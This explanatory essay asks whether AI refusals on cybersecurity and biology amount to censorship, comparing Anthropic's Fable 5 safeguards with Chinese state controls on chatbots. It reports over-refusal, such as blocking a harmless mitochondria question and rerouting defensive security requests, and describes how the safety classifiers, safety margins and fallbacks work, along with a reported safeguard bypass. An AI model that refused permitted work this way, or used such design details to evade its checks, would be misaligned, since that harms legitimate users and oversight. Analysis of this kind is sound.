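# Are AI Refusals on Cybersecurity and Biology a Form of Censorship?

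## How an AI model comes to refuse a cybersecurity or biology request

Companies that offer large AI models to the public set them to refuse many requests about hacking and dangerous biology, or to pass those requests to a weaker model. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, calls this censorship, and so does MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative American group that campaigns against restrictions on online speech. Anthropic, whose model Claude Fable 5 drew their complaint in June 2026, describes the practice as protection against misuse, because an answer that helps a security engineer or a biologist may also help someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

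In one very mild case that MRC Free Speech America collected, a screenshot from the social network X shows a user asking Fable 5 to confirm that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. The system stops, offers the user a chance to edit the question, and displays a notice that its safety measures cover most cybersecurity and biology topics and "may flag safe, normal content as well." Stops like this one result from a chain of separate mechanisms, only one of which is part of the model's own training.

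### The path of a request

A refusal happens when a model declines to answer all or part of a request, or when a filter attached to the model blocks the answer. The two can look much alike to the user, but they have quite different causes.

A model learns to refuse requests in the later stages of its training. It can already continue almost any text, including harmful instructions, so its developer trains it further on examples and ratings that favor some answers over others. For a dangerous request, the favored answer is a polite refusal. The model eventually declines such requests without being told to, including many that its trainers never thought of. This behavior, called trained refusal, is flexible but can fail, because training produces a tendency rather than a rule. People keep finding jailbreaks, unusual ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying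 Fable 5* (2026) therefore treats trained refusal as one layer of protection among several, none of which the company expects to be enough alone. This layer would not have blocked the question about mitochondria.

The request ran into the next safeguard, a classifier, which is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges to fall in a forbidden class. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes text. Anything the probe flags goes to a separate language model that Anthropic trained for the purpose, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. This way, Anthropic does not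 have to run a second language model on every exchange.

Anthropic trained this classifier on forbidden cyber exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks that its automated testers generated. It weighted the data toward long tasks in which the model works through many steps by itself, because it considers those the route to widespread abuse. The effect shows in a company test that asks a model to build attacks on the engine inside the Chrome browser. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but on average only after 27 turns, so a block can come well into a task.

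The next step depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the system falls back to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) and tells the user which model answered. When software developers connect their own programs to Fable 5, the system by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a category, and the developer has to arrange any second attempt.

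The fallback model, Opus 4.8, answers questions about mitochondria as well as Fable 5, or nearly so, but it is much worse at attacking software. Anthropic gave several models a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn these into working attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but is available only to vetted partners, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. When a request falls back to Opus 4.8, the user loses that extra capability but still gets whatever help the older model can give.

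Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also launched with a hidden restriction that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, while the cyber and biology limits redirected people openly. Within two days of the release, Anthropic revised its system card to describe a fallback for AI development as well.

The last layer comes after the conversation, when Anthropic analyzes past use for patterns of misuse and can cut off accounts. A month of questions might reveal a project that a single question seldom would. In September 2026 the company disclosed that it had cut off several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons research. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* both cover the case. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic does not know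 whether these people were trying to develop a deadly pathogen. If a company cannot establish intent after reviewing an account's activity, a classifier is unlikely to identify it from one message.

### Dual-use requests

Much of the knowledge in cybersecurity and biology is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, a program's owner might ask a model to search the program's code for vulnerabilities, flaws that would let an outsider in, in order to repair them. An attacker who wants to exploit those flaws can type the identical request.

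The same is true in biology, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research that isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone who read only the middle of either project might well think it was sinister. Anthropic adds that sophisticated malicious actors know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

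In cybersecurity, Anthropic responded by sorting requests by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. In a later post on the classifiers, Anthropic lists four classes. Prohibited use includes writing ransomware and sabotaging industrial machinery, which benefit attackers far more than defenders, though the company concedes that defenders regularly do some of the prohibited activities. High-risk dual use covers the daily work of penetration testers, whom organizations hire to break into their own systems. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Debugging, installing patches and asking about historical vulnerabilities count as benign.

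The classifier aims to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk classes. Anthropic says that context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization, distinguishes legitimate requests in the high-risk class from the rest. The text of a request doesn't provide this context in a form that anyone can check, since a malicious user can make the same claims as a legitimate one. The company says it expects to keep blocking this class until it can better limit access to people it knows to be acting in good faith, which is the purpose of its verified access programs.

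### The safety margin

The classifier is designed to block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin and says a request "has to look very clearly safe" to get through.

There are two reasons to set a classifier's boundary wide enough to block some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones. The first is that classifiers make mistakes. If the boundary sits exactly at the edge of the dangerous material, every mistake in the permissive direction lets something dangerous through, whereas with a wider margin most such mistakes let through something harmless. The second is that the margin helps protect against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unblock only one specific behavior, so an attacker who gets a short distance past the boundary is still among harmless requests and needs a much better jailbreak to reach the dangerous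 material.

Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. The day after release, Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* that Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, had complained that the model rejected anything tangentially related to her field, even reading a blog post. Anthropic does not really contest complaints of this kind. It had predicted the frustration and accepted it so that it could offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

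The margin can also grow after launch. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and a US export-control order led Anthropic to take the model offline. Before the model returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Yet the company's own tests had found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described what the technique had unlocked as routine defensive work. If that is right, ordinary programmers had more harmless requests blocked so that Anthropic could restrict a capability that other models already offered.

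### A base-rate example

Improving the classifier's accuracy alone would reduce the problem much less than one would hope. The arithmetic below shows why, using only invented numbers.

Suppose that a model receives a million biology requests and that 10 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That sounds like an excellent filter. It stops 9.9 malicious requests on average, call it 10. It also stops 1% of the remaining 999,990, which is about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of blocked requests that are malicious is then

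9.9 / (9.9 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The culprit is the base rate, the proportion of malicious requests in the whole. When almost everyone is innocent, even a small error rate among the innocent swamps a near-perfect detection rate among the guilty. It follows that a block is very poor evidence against the person who receives it.

A classifier typically produces a score, and its operator picks the threshold above which the system blocks. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

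| Threshold (invented figures) | Malicious requests stopped, of 10 | Malicious requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Middle: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 | about 10,000 |
| Strict: catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 5% | 9.99 | 0.01 | about 50,000 |

Moving from the loose setting to the middle one blocks 9,000 more harmless requests and stops 0.9 more malicious ones, or 10,000 harmless requests blocked for each malicious one stopped. Moving from middle to strict blocks another 40,000 harmless requests and stops only 0.09 more malicious ones, or roughly 444,000 for each. The strict setting makes sense only if letting one malicious request through does, on average, more than 444,000 times the damage of one wrongful block. That may be easy to believe of a request that contributes to an epidemic,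 but not of one that contributes to defacing a website.

The example overstates the filter's effectiveness because real attackers rephrase and try again, so a 99% chance of stopping each request does not mean a 99% chance of stopping each attacker. But it also understates it in another way, because a dangerous project takes many requests, and an attacker who gets one past the filter is still far from having a weapon.

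### Fable 5's biology filter and its revisions

This helps explain the mitochondria incident. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, a far stricter threshold than any in the table. In the System Card, Anthropic judged that the underlying model fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, the point at which a model can stand in for scarce world-class experts. But it said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts. In its August post, Anthropic gives the danger as one reason for the broad block.

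The other reason was time. Telling a dangerous biology question from a safe one is much harder than recognizing that a message is about biology, and Anthropic had not finished building a classifier that could do it. Waiting would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so the company released it with the crude filter and kept refining it. In effect, biologists bore the burden of giving everyone else earlier access. More than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback, according to launch figures that SecurityWeek relayed, but that figure covers all users, most of whom were not asking about biology.

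Anthropic released the refined version on August 7, 2026. To make it, the company rewrote the classifier's "constitution," the rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It got feedback from experts inside and outside the company, generated new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. In the invented example, the same cut in the middle row would reduce the 10,000 harmless blocks to 1,500.

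Fewer blocks can come from a more accurate classifier, which is pure gain, or from a looser threshold, which lets more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it moved the boundary and that the classifier got better at fine distinctions. It also says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no number for that check, so we can't tell from the 85% how much safety, if any, the company gave up. The 85% also refers to different things in different places. In August it referred to biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the September version, it refers more narrowly to how often the safeguards fire on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

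The cyber filter loosened in September too. Anthropic said users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a rule change rather than better detection. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Requests for penetration testing still go to an Opus model.

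By November the company had released Fable 5.2, which in early testing produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports these figures and Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. Blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, rightly cautions that the 55% figure comes from the company's own trials and does not give any particular user's chance of being blocked. He also mentions an independent evaluation in which the system rerouted a plainly defensive request for a plan to harden an application against attack.

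Most biology research tasks remain blocked in Fable 5.2, and the term "false positive" can be misleading here. Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on content outside the scope of its rules. Virology, toxicology and molecular design are within that scope. When the system sends a vaccine researcher's question to Opus 5, the classifier is therefore working as Anthropic intended, and the company doesn't count this as a false positive, although the researcher may be as harmless as the person who asked about mitochondria.

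## What counts as censorship

One person might say that Anthropic censored the vaccine researcher whose question went to Opus 5, and another that no private company can censor anybody. They could agree on every fact about the classifier and still disagree, because they mean different things by the word. Scholars, lawyers and campaigners use it in at least four ways, and five cases show how far apart these uses are:

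- Tiananmen: a Chinese model declines a question about the army's killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) finds this kind of domestic political focus in the refusals of Chinese-developed models.
- Exploits: an American company decides on its own to block requests for exploits.
- Exploits after talks: the company sets up the same block after talks with its government.
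- Mitochondria: a classifier blocks a harmless biology question by mistake.
- Journal: a scientific journal prints a study of a dangerous virus but leaves out the method, for fear that someone will misuse it.

### Suppression by the state

Under the narrowest definition, only governments can censor. In Econlib's *Private firms cannot censor* (2020), an economist describes a panel on which another speaker accused social media companies of censorship for taking material down. The economist replied that the companies had behaved badly but had not censored anyone. He said that Hillsdale College had not censored anyone either when it didn't invite a Marxist to the panel, because it was using its own property as it wished.

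Zeeman, in *Modalities of censorship in history production* (2026), calls the scholarly version of this view "restrictive" and says it dominated until the 1980s. Its adherents see censorship as a deliberate and systematic violation of basic rights by a state, or by a body that acts like one.

Even people who define censorship more broadly have good reasons to single out states. The philosopher J. P. Messina, who defends a broader definition in *Private Censorship* (2024), points out that states have unusually strong interests in restricting speech, since they need to coordinate people and hold on to power. They can also imprison those who disobey. One of his examples is Charles Schenck, general secretary of the American Socialist Party, who went to prison over a wartime pamphlet urging draftees to resist conscription. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the conviction, reasoning that nobody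 has a right to shout fire in a crowded theater. A widely accepted rule thus helped justify imprisoning a man for a political argument.

The state-only definition is harder to apply when a state acts through someone else. In Ex Urbe's *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*, the historian Ada Palmer uses the term "middleman censorship" when pressure leads one person or organization to censor another's work, as when a nervous publisher pulls a controversial title. The historian Antoon De Baets, whom Zeeman quotes, likewise includes control that someone imposes "with the connivance of the government or other powers." A company's block on exploits that follows talks with officials might qualify, depending on whether the officials threatened the company, made a request, or merely gave it new information.

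### The First Amendment and Article 19

American constitutional law draws nearly the same line. The First Amendment bars only the government and those who act for it from abridging freedom of speech, a limit lawyers call the state-action rule. According to FIRE's *'Private Censorship' with J.P. Messina*, a podcast from an American free-speech group, private institutions are generally free to restrict speech. If a company blocks someone's question on its own initiative, that person therefore has no First Amendment claim against the company.

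The First Amendment may even protect Anthropic's refusals. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does, and that a government may not override those choices just to get a better balance of views. If the same reasoning covers a model's refusals, a law ordering Anthropic to answer exploit requests would restrict the company's own speech.

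It is unclear whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs as its developer's speech. Unlike a platform, which chooses among posts that people wrote, a model composes new answers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, wondered whether any human being has made an expressive choice when an AI tool decides which posts to remove. *Unsettled Law* (2024) explains that if a model's outputs are its developer's speech, the government has to pass a demanding test before it can regulate them. The stricter version of that test requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. If the outputs aren't speech at all, the government has wide latitude. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that the amendment does cover AI-generated content, partly because such content bears on democratic self-government. That argument would help a company because it would make it hard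 for the government either to forbid refusals or to require them.

International human rights law focuses more on the listener. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty adopted in 1966, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds." This fits AI refusals fairly well, because the person refused is usually looking for information. The right also applies across borders. According to *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025), human rights standards limit restrictions on communications systems that operate from abroad, so a government that cut its citizens off from a foreign model would have to justify it.

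A state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction meets three conditions:

- Legality: the restriction rests on a law clear enough for people to know in advance what it forbids.
- Legitimate aim: it protects the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- Necessity: the aim really requires the restriction, and the restriction goes no further than the aim requires.

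Courts apply a very similar test under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which turns this test into instructions for language models, lists some of its requirements. The law must contain safeguards against arbitrary use, the restriction must answer "a pressing social need," and the national courts must have given relevant and sufficient reasons.

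A law that made companies refuse questions about Tiananmen would probably fail this test, because keeping people ignorant of a massacre is not a listed aim. A government could invoke public order, but it would then have to show that the refusals were necessary to maintain it. (China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it, so it is not bound by it.) The aim of a law that made companies block exploits would fit the list much more easily, and the argument would be about necessity. Critics could say that the law stopped too much defensive work, or that attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

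The test doesn't cover a block that a company adopts by itself, because the covenant binds states. If the test were applied literally to companies, every company policy would fail the legality requirement, since companies don't make laws. Using the test as an analogy means reading "law" as something like clear, published rules. European courts can also address private restrictions by asking whether the state has failed in a positive obligation to secure freedom of expression, but the complaint is still against the state.

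### Suppression by anyone with the power to do it

In ordinary speech, "censorship" covers more than it does in law. Messina gives the example of the American television network CBS, which cut a musical short critical of Chinese censorship from its drama *The Good Fight*. He also mentions the German students who publicly burned books in 1933 on their own initiative. Both seem to be censorship, even though no official ordered them. Cohen and Cohen observe in *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'* that the phrase "government censorship" would be redundant if only governments could censor.

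Philosophers Cohen and Cohen of Georgia State University offer about the broadest definition of censorship as a deliberate act. They say it happens when one agent intentionally suppresses, denies or withholds another's liberty to express themselves or otherwise communicate. This includes parents quieting their children at bedtime and a journal editor rejecting a manuscript without sending it to reviewers. Cohen and Cohen accept these results and treat censorship as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people lose the liberty, how effectively it is suppressed, in how many contexts and for how long. By that measure, a system that passes a request to Opus 4.8 censors less than one that returns nothing.

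Messina thinks this is too broad. If every restraint on speech counts, he says, it is unclear why anyone would care to talk about censorship. He therefore limits censorship to attempts to suppress expressive content on the grounds that it is dangerous, that it threatens moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or that it harms the suppressor's material interests. A teacher who makes students raise their hands isn't censoring, because she isn't trying to suppress any content. An editor who turns down a story for lack of space isn't censoring either, but one who kills a story to please an advertiser is. The Washington Examiner's *Does it take a government to censor?*, a review of the book, objects that the definition still covers ordinary editorial decisions, since editors constantly look after their material interests.

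On Messina's account, a company that blocks exploit requests because it thinks the answers are dangerous is censoring, even if it has no political motive. Some AI researchers define the word just as broadly. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) defines censorship as the deliberate restriction, modification or suppression of a model's outputs, and expressly includes measures against harmful content. A footnote drops the requirement that it be deliberate, because outsiders often cannot tell what a developer intended.

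One might object that a refusal does not silence anyone. Censorship ordinarily involves a censor who comes between a speaker and an audience. When Fable 5 refuses a request, no one is keeping a willing speaker from reaching the user. The company has declined to supply an answer, much as an author may decline to write a book.

This argument has some merit, but it applies equally to the refusal about Tiananmen, which has exactly the same form. The obvious way to distinguish the cases is that the Chinese state restricts what the company may offer, so the company is itself being censored. Accepting that distinction as sufficient means returning to the state-only definition. Anyone who finds it insufficient has to say, as Messina does, that preventing people from getting content can be enough to count as censorship.

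### Suppression of ideas

Another way to narrow the word is by what is suppressed, regardless of who suppresses it. In his introduction to the Getty's *Censorship and Silencing*, Robert Post quotes a report in which the advocacy group People for the American Way counted 300 incidents of attempted censorship, defined as efforts to remove books and other materials from classrooms, libraries or curricula "for ideological or sectarian reasons." Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, where they reserve "censorship" for refusals tied to political sensitivity.

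In UChicago News' *What is the difference between 'censorship' and 'information control'*, Palmer explains that copyright law can keep a book published in the United States from readers in Australia. The effect on those readers is the same as that of a ban, but the restriction doesn't come from anyone's dislike of the book's ideas.

On this definition, a block on exploits isn't censorship, because a user can still defend any opinion about computer security. There is also a plausible reason to care more about opinions than about code. Langton (2026), in *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, describes the First Amendment as a rule that protects only some speech acts because they matter more than others, perhaps as expressions of political opinion. The definition therefore appeals to people who want to condemn the Tiananmen refusal but not safety refusals.

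"Ideas" covers more than "viewpoints" does. A method for growing a virus is not a position in any debate, but it is an idea in the ordinary sense, and a scientist who can't learn it loses some understanding as well as a tool. "Ideological" is also hard to define narrowly. Post remarks that whatever books a state buys for a library, and whatever speech it funds, its reasons can properly be called ideological. A company's judgment that some knowledge is too dangerous for the general public also depends on how much it values open access to that knowledge, so the judgment is not purely technical, though the company might say it is.

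### Selection as censorship

A group of scholars influenced by the French thinkers Michel Foucault and Pierre Bourdieu would find all of these definitions too narrow. Their approach, known as new censorship theory, holds that power shapes speech long before any official intervenes, because professions, genres and language itself determine what a person can intelligibly say. The literary scholar Michael Holquist summarized this view as "Censorship is," meaning that censorship is a normal condition of speaking and it makes no sense to be for or against it.

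A language model could hardly hold a useful conversation without training that favors some answers over others. On this theory, that training is censorship, so the model's helpful answers are as much a product of censorship as its refusals are.

The historian Robert Darnton objects that if everything is censorship, the concept becomes useless for analysis. Zeeman replies that censorship can be everywhere and still take different forms, so scholars can study how it works in different places. This is a fair reply for historians, but it doesn't much help someone decide whether a particular refusal should be called censorship. Post has the more serious worry that the theory obscures differences among kinds of power, making suppression by state legal action look equivalent to suppression by the market, and that it loses sight of the courage of writers who resist a tyrannical regime.

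In "The Ontology of Censorship," the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that since selection is everywhere, people who complain of censorship must be objecting to who made the selection. Candea, in *Silencing oneself, silencing others*, relays Schauer's example of American libraries. Few Americans mind that librarians choose which books to stock, but many would mind if the government told librarians which books to drop. Some books are missing from the shelves either way. In Post's summary of the argument, people reach a conclusion about who should hold "content-determining authority" and then label it "censorship." Schauer adds that the talk of expertise and institutional competence in these disputes can also be, less charitably, "the language of turf."

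This describes the dispute over Fable 5's biology filter quite well. Biologists already have funders, safety committees and journals that help decide which experiments are too dangerous to do or publish. A classifier moves part of that authority to a software company. Some biologists might accept a restriction from their colleagues but resent the same one from Anthropic.

The anthropologist Candea suggests that people tend to accept silencing from experts who visibly restrain themselves, and to resent it from experts who demand much more of others than of themselves. He thinks this may help explain why academics broadly accept peer review, while many people under state socialism did not accept their censors.

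### The five cases compared

The table applies each definition to the five cases.

| Definition | Tiananmen | Exploits | Exploits after talks | Mitochondria | Journal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only states censor | Yes, if state rules lie behind it | No | Only if the state pressed for it | No | No |
| Anyone can, on purpose: Cohen and Cohen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not if it was an accident | Yes |
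| Anyone can, for certain reasons: Messina | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The target must be ideas or viewpoints | Yes | No | No, unless the officials had a political aim | No | No |
| All selection is censorship: new censorship theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The label means that the wrong people decided: Schauer | Yes, to most critics of the Chinese state | Yes to some security researchers, no to the company | Depends on one's view of the government's role | Yes to those who reject the company's authority over biology | Usually no |

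Refusing to discuss Tiananmen is the only case that counts as censorship under almost any definition. That makes it a very effective comparison for critics of safety refusals, but a poor way to test whether the comparison is fair.

Under the state-only definition, the exploit block is not censorship because a company imposed it. It also falls outside the definition by ideas, because it does not target ideas. These reasons are independent, so if the company sets up the block under pressure from officials, only the second still applies. The user may see the same message as before and have no way of knowing that the block is now censorship under the state-only definition.

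The mitochondria case is hard to classify. Cohen and Cohen rule out accidental censorship, such as a neighbor's lawnmower drowning out a conversation on the next patio. Fable 5's original biology filter, however, was broad by design. Nobody at the company chose to withhold this particular fact about mitochondria, but somebody did choose to withhold a category that contained it, which makes the refusal less accidental than the lawnmower noise. Blocking a harmless fact by mistake probably still counts as censorship on Messina's definition, just as a censor who bans a harmless book in the belief that it is dangerous has still censored it.

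The journal is the most awkward comparison for critics, because every definition in the table except Schauer's classifies its decision the same way as the company's own exploit block. Someone who calls the exploit block censorship but thinks the journal merely acted responsibly therefore needs a reason that the other definitions don't supply. A journal's editors may understand the science better, or a single company's filter may affect many more people, but these are reasons to trust one decision more than the other. They don't show that the two are different kinds of act.

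### Whether it is censorship and whether it is wrong

Whether an act is censorship and whether it is wrong are separate questions, though people who argue about AI refusals often treat them as one. The economist at the Hillsdale panel thought that the social media companies had acted badly but had not censored. Messina describes the reverse. He imagines that CBS executives are about to broadcast a scene in which characters build a bomb from household goods, shown accurately and step by step, and set it off at a political rally much like one that is about to take place in reality. The executives cut the scene because they think it will inspire violence. This is censorship by Messina's definition, but if the executives are right about the danger, they have done nothing wrong. He thinks they may even have had a duty to cut the scene.

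The bomb scene closely resembles a safety refusal, so a critic who shows that refusals meet Messina's definition of censorship still has to show that they are wrong. Messina argues that private censorship is easier to justify than state censorship, because nobody goes to jail and people can usually speak or find information elsewhere. A legal ban on private censorship would also give the state a new power over editors and platforms, which it might well abuse. But he takes seriously the philosopher John Stuart Mill's warning that social pressure can leave "fewer means of escape" than the law does.

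In *The Censor's Burden*, Joshi (2024) argues that a justified censor needs good grounds for believing both that a claim is true and that no future evidence could meaningfully challenge it. Few censors could meet that standard on a contested empirical matter. This is a strong argument against suppressing opinions, but it applies poorly to exploits, which companies withhold because they work and could do harm, not because they might be false. Critics would do better to challenge a company on how dangerous an answer is or how much good it would have done, since it can be badly mistaken about either.

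Dwyer, in *Censorship*, thinks that we should at least try to define censorship before discussing whether it is wrong. She proposes a neutral definition, on which censorship is the imposition of constraints. If we define it as something always to be rejected, she argues, we only assert what the would-be censor denies and give no reason to reject anything. Cohen and Cohen agree, and think that using the word to condemn plainly confuses conceptual questions with moral ones.

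But people very commonly use "censorship" to condemn, and it is easy to slip into using it that way. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025), a guide for people who build AI systems, warns that refusals "when done to an extreme" can lead to censorship. In that usage, a moderate refusal may be the same kind of act as an excessive one, but only the excessive one is called censorship. Readers therefore have to decide how much refusing is too much before they know whether the word applies. In *The Illegal Process*, the legal scholar James Grimmelmann raises a related doubt about internet filtering, asking whether a writer who calls it "censorship" does so for linguistic precision or for rhetorical force.

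Even the neutral definitions are somewhat influenced by the moral question. Messina excludes the raised hand and the ordinary rejection letter because a word that covered them would no longer identify anything worth worrying about. That is a judgment about what deserves worry, though a much weaker one than saying that every act the definition covers is wrong. The state-only definition also appeals most to people who already think state power is the main threat to speech.

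A definition of censorship can leave open whether a particular refusal is wrong, but its author usually had some view of which acts need scrutiny. A larger problem is that most listeners will hear the word as an accusation, even if the speaker uses it in Messina's sense and means only that Anthropic suppresses some content because it judges that content dangerous. Anthropic says openly that it does this.

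## How states control what AI models say, and why safety refusals are compared with it

The Chinese government has published much of the procedure that leads companies to build models that refuse questions about Tiananmen, including the scores a model needs on a test of its refusals.

### From a political duty to a refusal

China's controls on AI output start with the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enacted in August 2023. The rules require AI output to conform to "socialist core values." In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) of LMU Munich quote some of the prohibitions, including those on output that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms "the nation's image." Noels and colleagues point out that the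 same rules forbid the promotion of terrorism, violence, obscenity and discrimination. The rules therefore combine political duties with duties that many other governments would recognize.

A company must assess the safety of any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, and register it with the regulator, before launching it. In practice, this includes any general-purpose chatbot. The phrase "socialist core values" is too vague to test a model against, so the authorities have issued supporting documents that turn the duty into practical requirements. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes how an earlier draft did this. The current document is a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu,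 Alibaba's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under the heading of socialist core values, including inciting subversion, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as terrorism and pornography. The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and bad answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The list doesn't name cyberattacks or biological weapons, though a question about either could fall under terrorism or national security. It doesn't mention Tiananmen or any other event either, so each company has to work out which questions belong in the state's categories.

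The main text and an appendix of reference methods describe roughly this sequence:

1. The company samples each source of training text and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy." It then filters whatever it has collected with keywords, classifiers and human spot checks.
2. It builds a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight socialist-values risks, and updates it every week.
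3. It trains the model further on examples that annotators have labeled for safety. A reviewer has to approve every one of these examples.
4. It puts at least 1,000 test questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
5. It tests the model's refusals on two separate banks of questions.
6. After launch, it screens what users type and suspends service to people who keep entering forbidden material.

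The fifth step, which most directly concerns refusals, uses two banks of questions. One holds at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, and the other holds at least 500 that it must not refuse. Testers draw at least 300 from each. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs." A company therefore can't pass by making its model avoid Chinese politics. The model has to discuss the subject, and its answers have to pass the test for the 31 risks. This control is broader than refusal, so counting only refusals underestimates it.

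It is less clear how strictly officials apply all this. Tech Jack Solutions notes that standards with the prefix GB/T, like this one, are recommended rather than mandatory. The refusal scores also appear only in the reference appendix. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so fast. But the standard expressly supports registration, so a company that wants to register a chatbot has a reason to meet it. The regulator may also expect more than the published minimums. Ball and Hackemann relay a 2024 report that it expected companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist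 Party.

A user in China who asks about Tiananmen may run into any of several layers of control. A keyword filter can block the question immediately. If the user rewords it, the model may still decline because of its training, or may know little about the event because the company filtered the training text. If the model produces an answer, another filter can remove it. Financial Times journalists saw this happen in 2024, when a refusal replaced a reply critical of President Xi Jinping that the Chinese model Yi-large had already written.

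### Political refusals in numbers

Noels and colleagues measured how such rules might show up in practice. They asked 14 American, European, Israeli, Chinese and Russian models, all from 2024, to talk about 2,371 political figures, using the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of the 156,486 answers they analyzed were refusals, but DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often about Russians. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, DeepSeek replied that it could not answer because it was an assistant created "to be helpful and harmless," almost the same words American companies use to describe their own safety training.

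Noels and colleagues also counted omissions, meaning cases where a model left out an accusation or praise that at least 80% of the models included. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but left out a lot, as one might expect from a company that has to pass both refusal tests. The evidence for this is thin, though, because the models agreed on an accusation for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Most of the models were also Western, so some of these omissions may be ordinary disagreement.

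Google's Gemini, with its safety filters at their default setting, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. No American law required this. Google may have wanted to avoid controversy in its home country. So a model that refuses most often when asked about its own country's politicians is not necessarily following its government's orders, and we can't tell which models are by comparing refusal rates alone.

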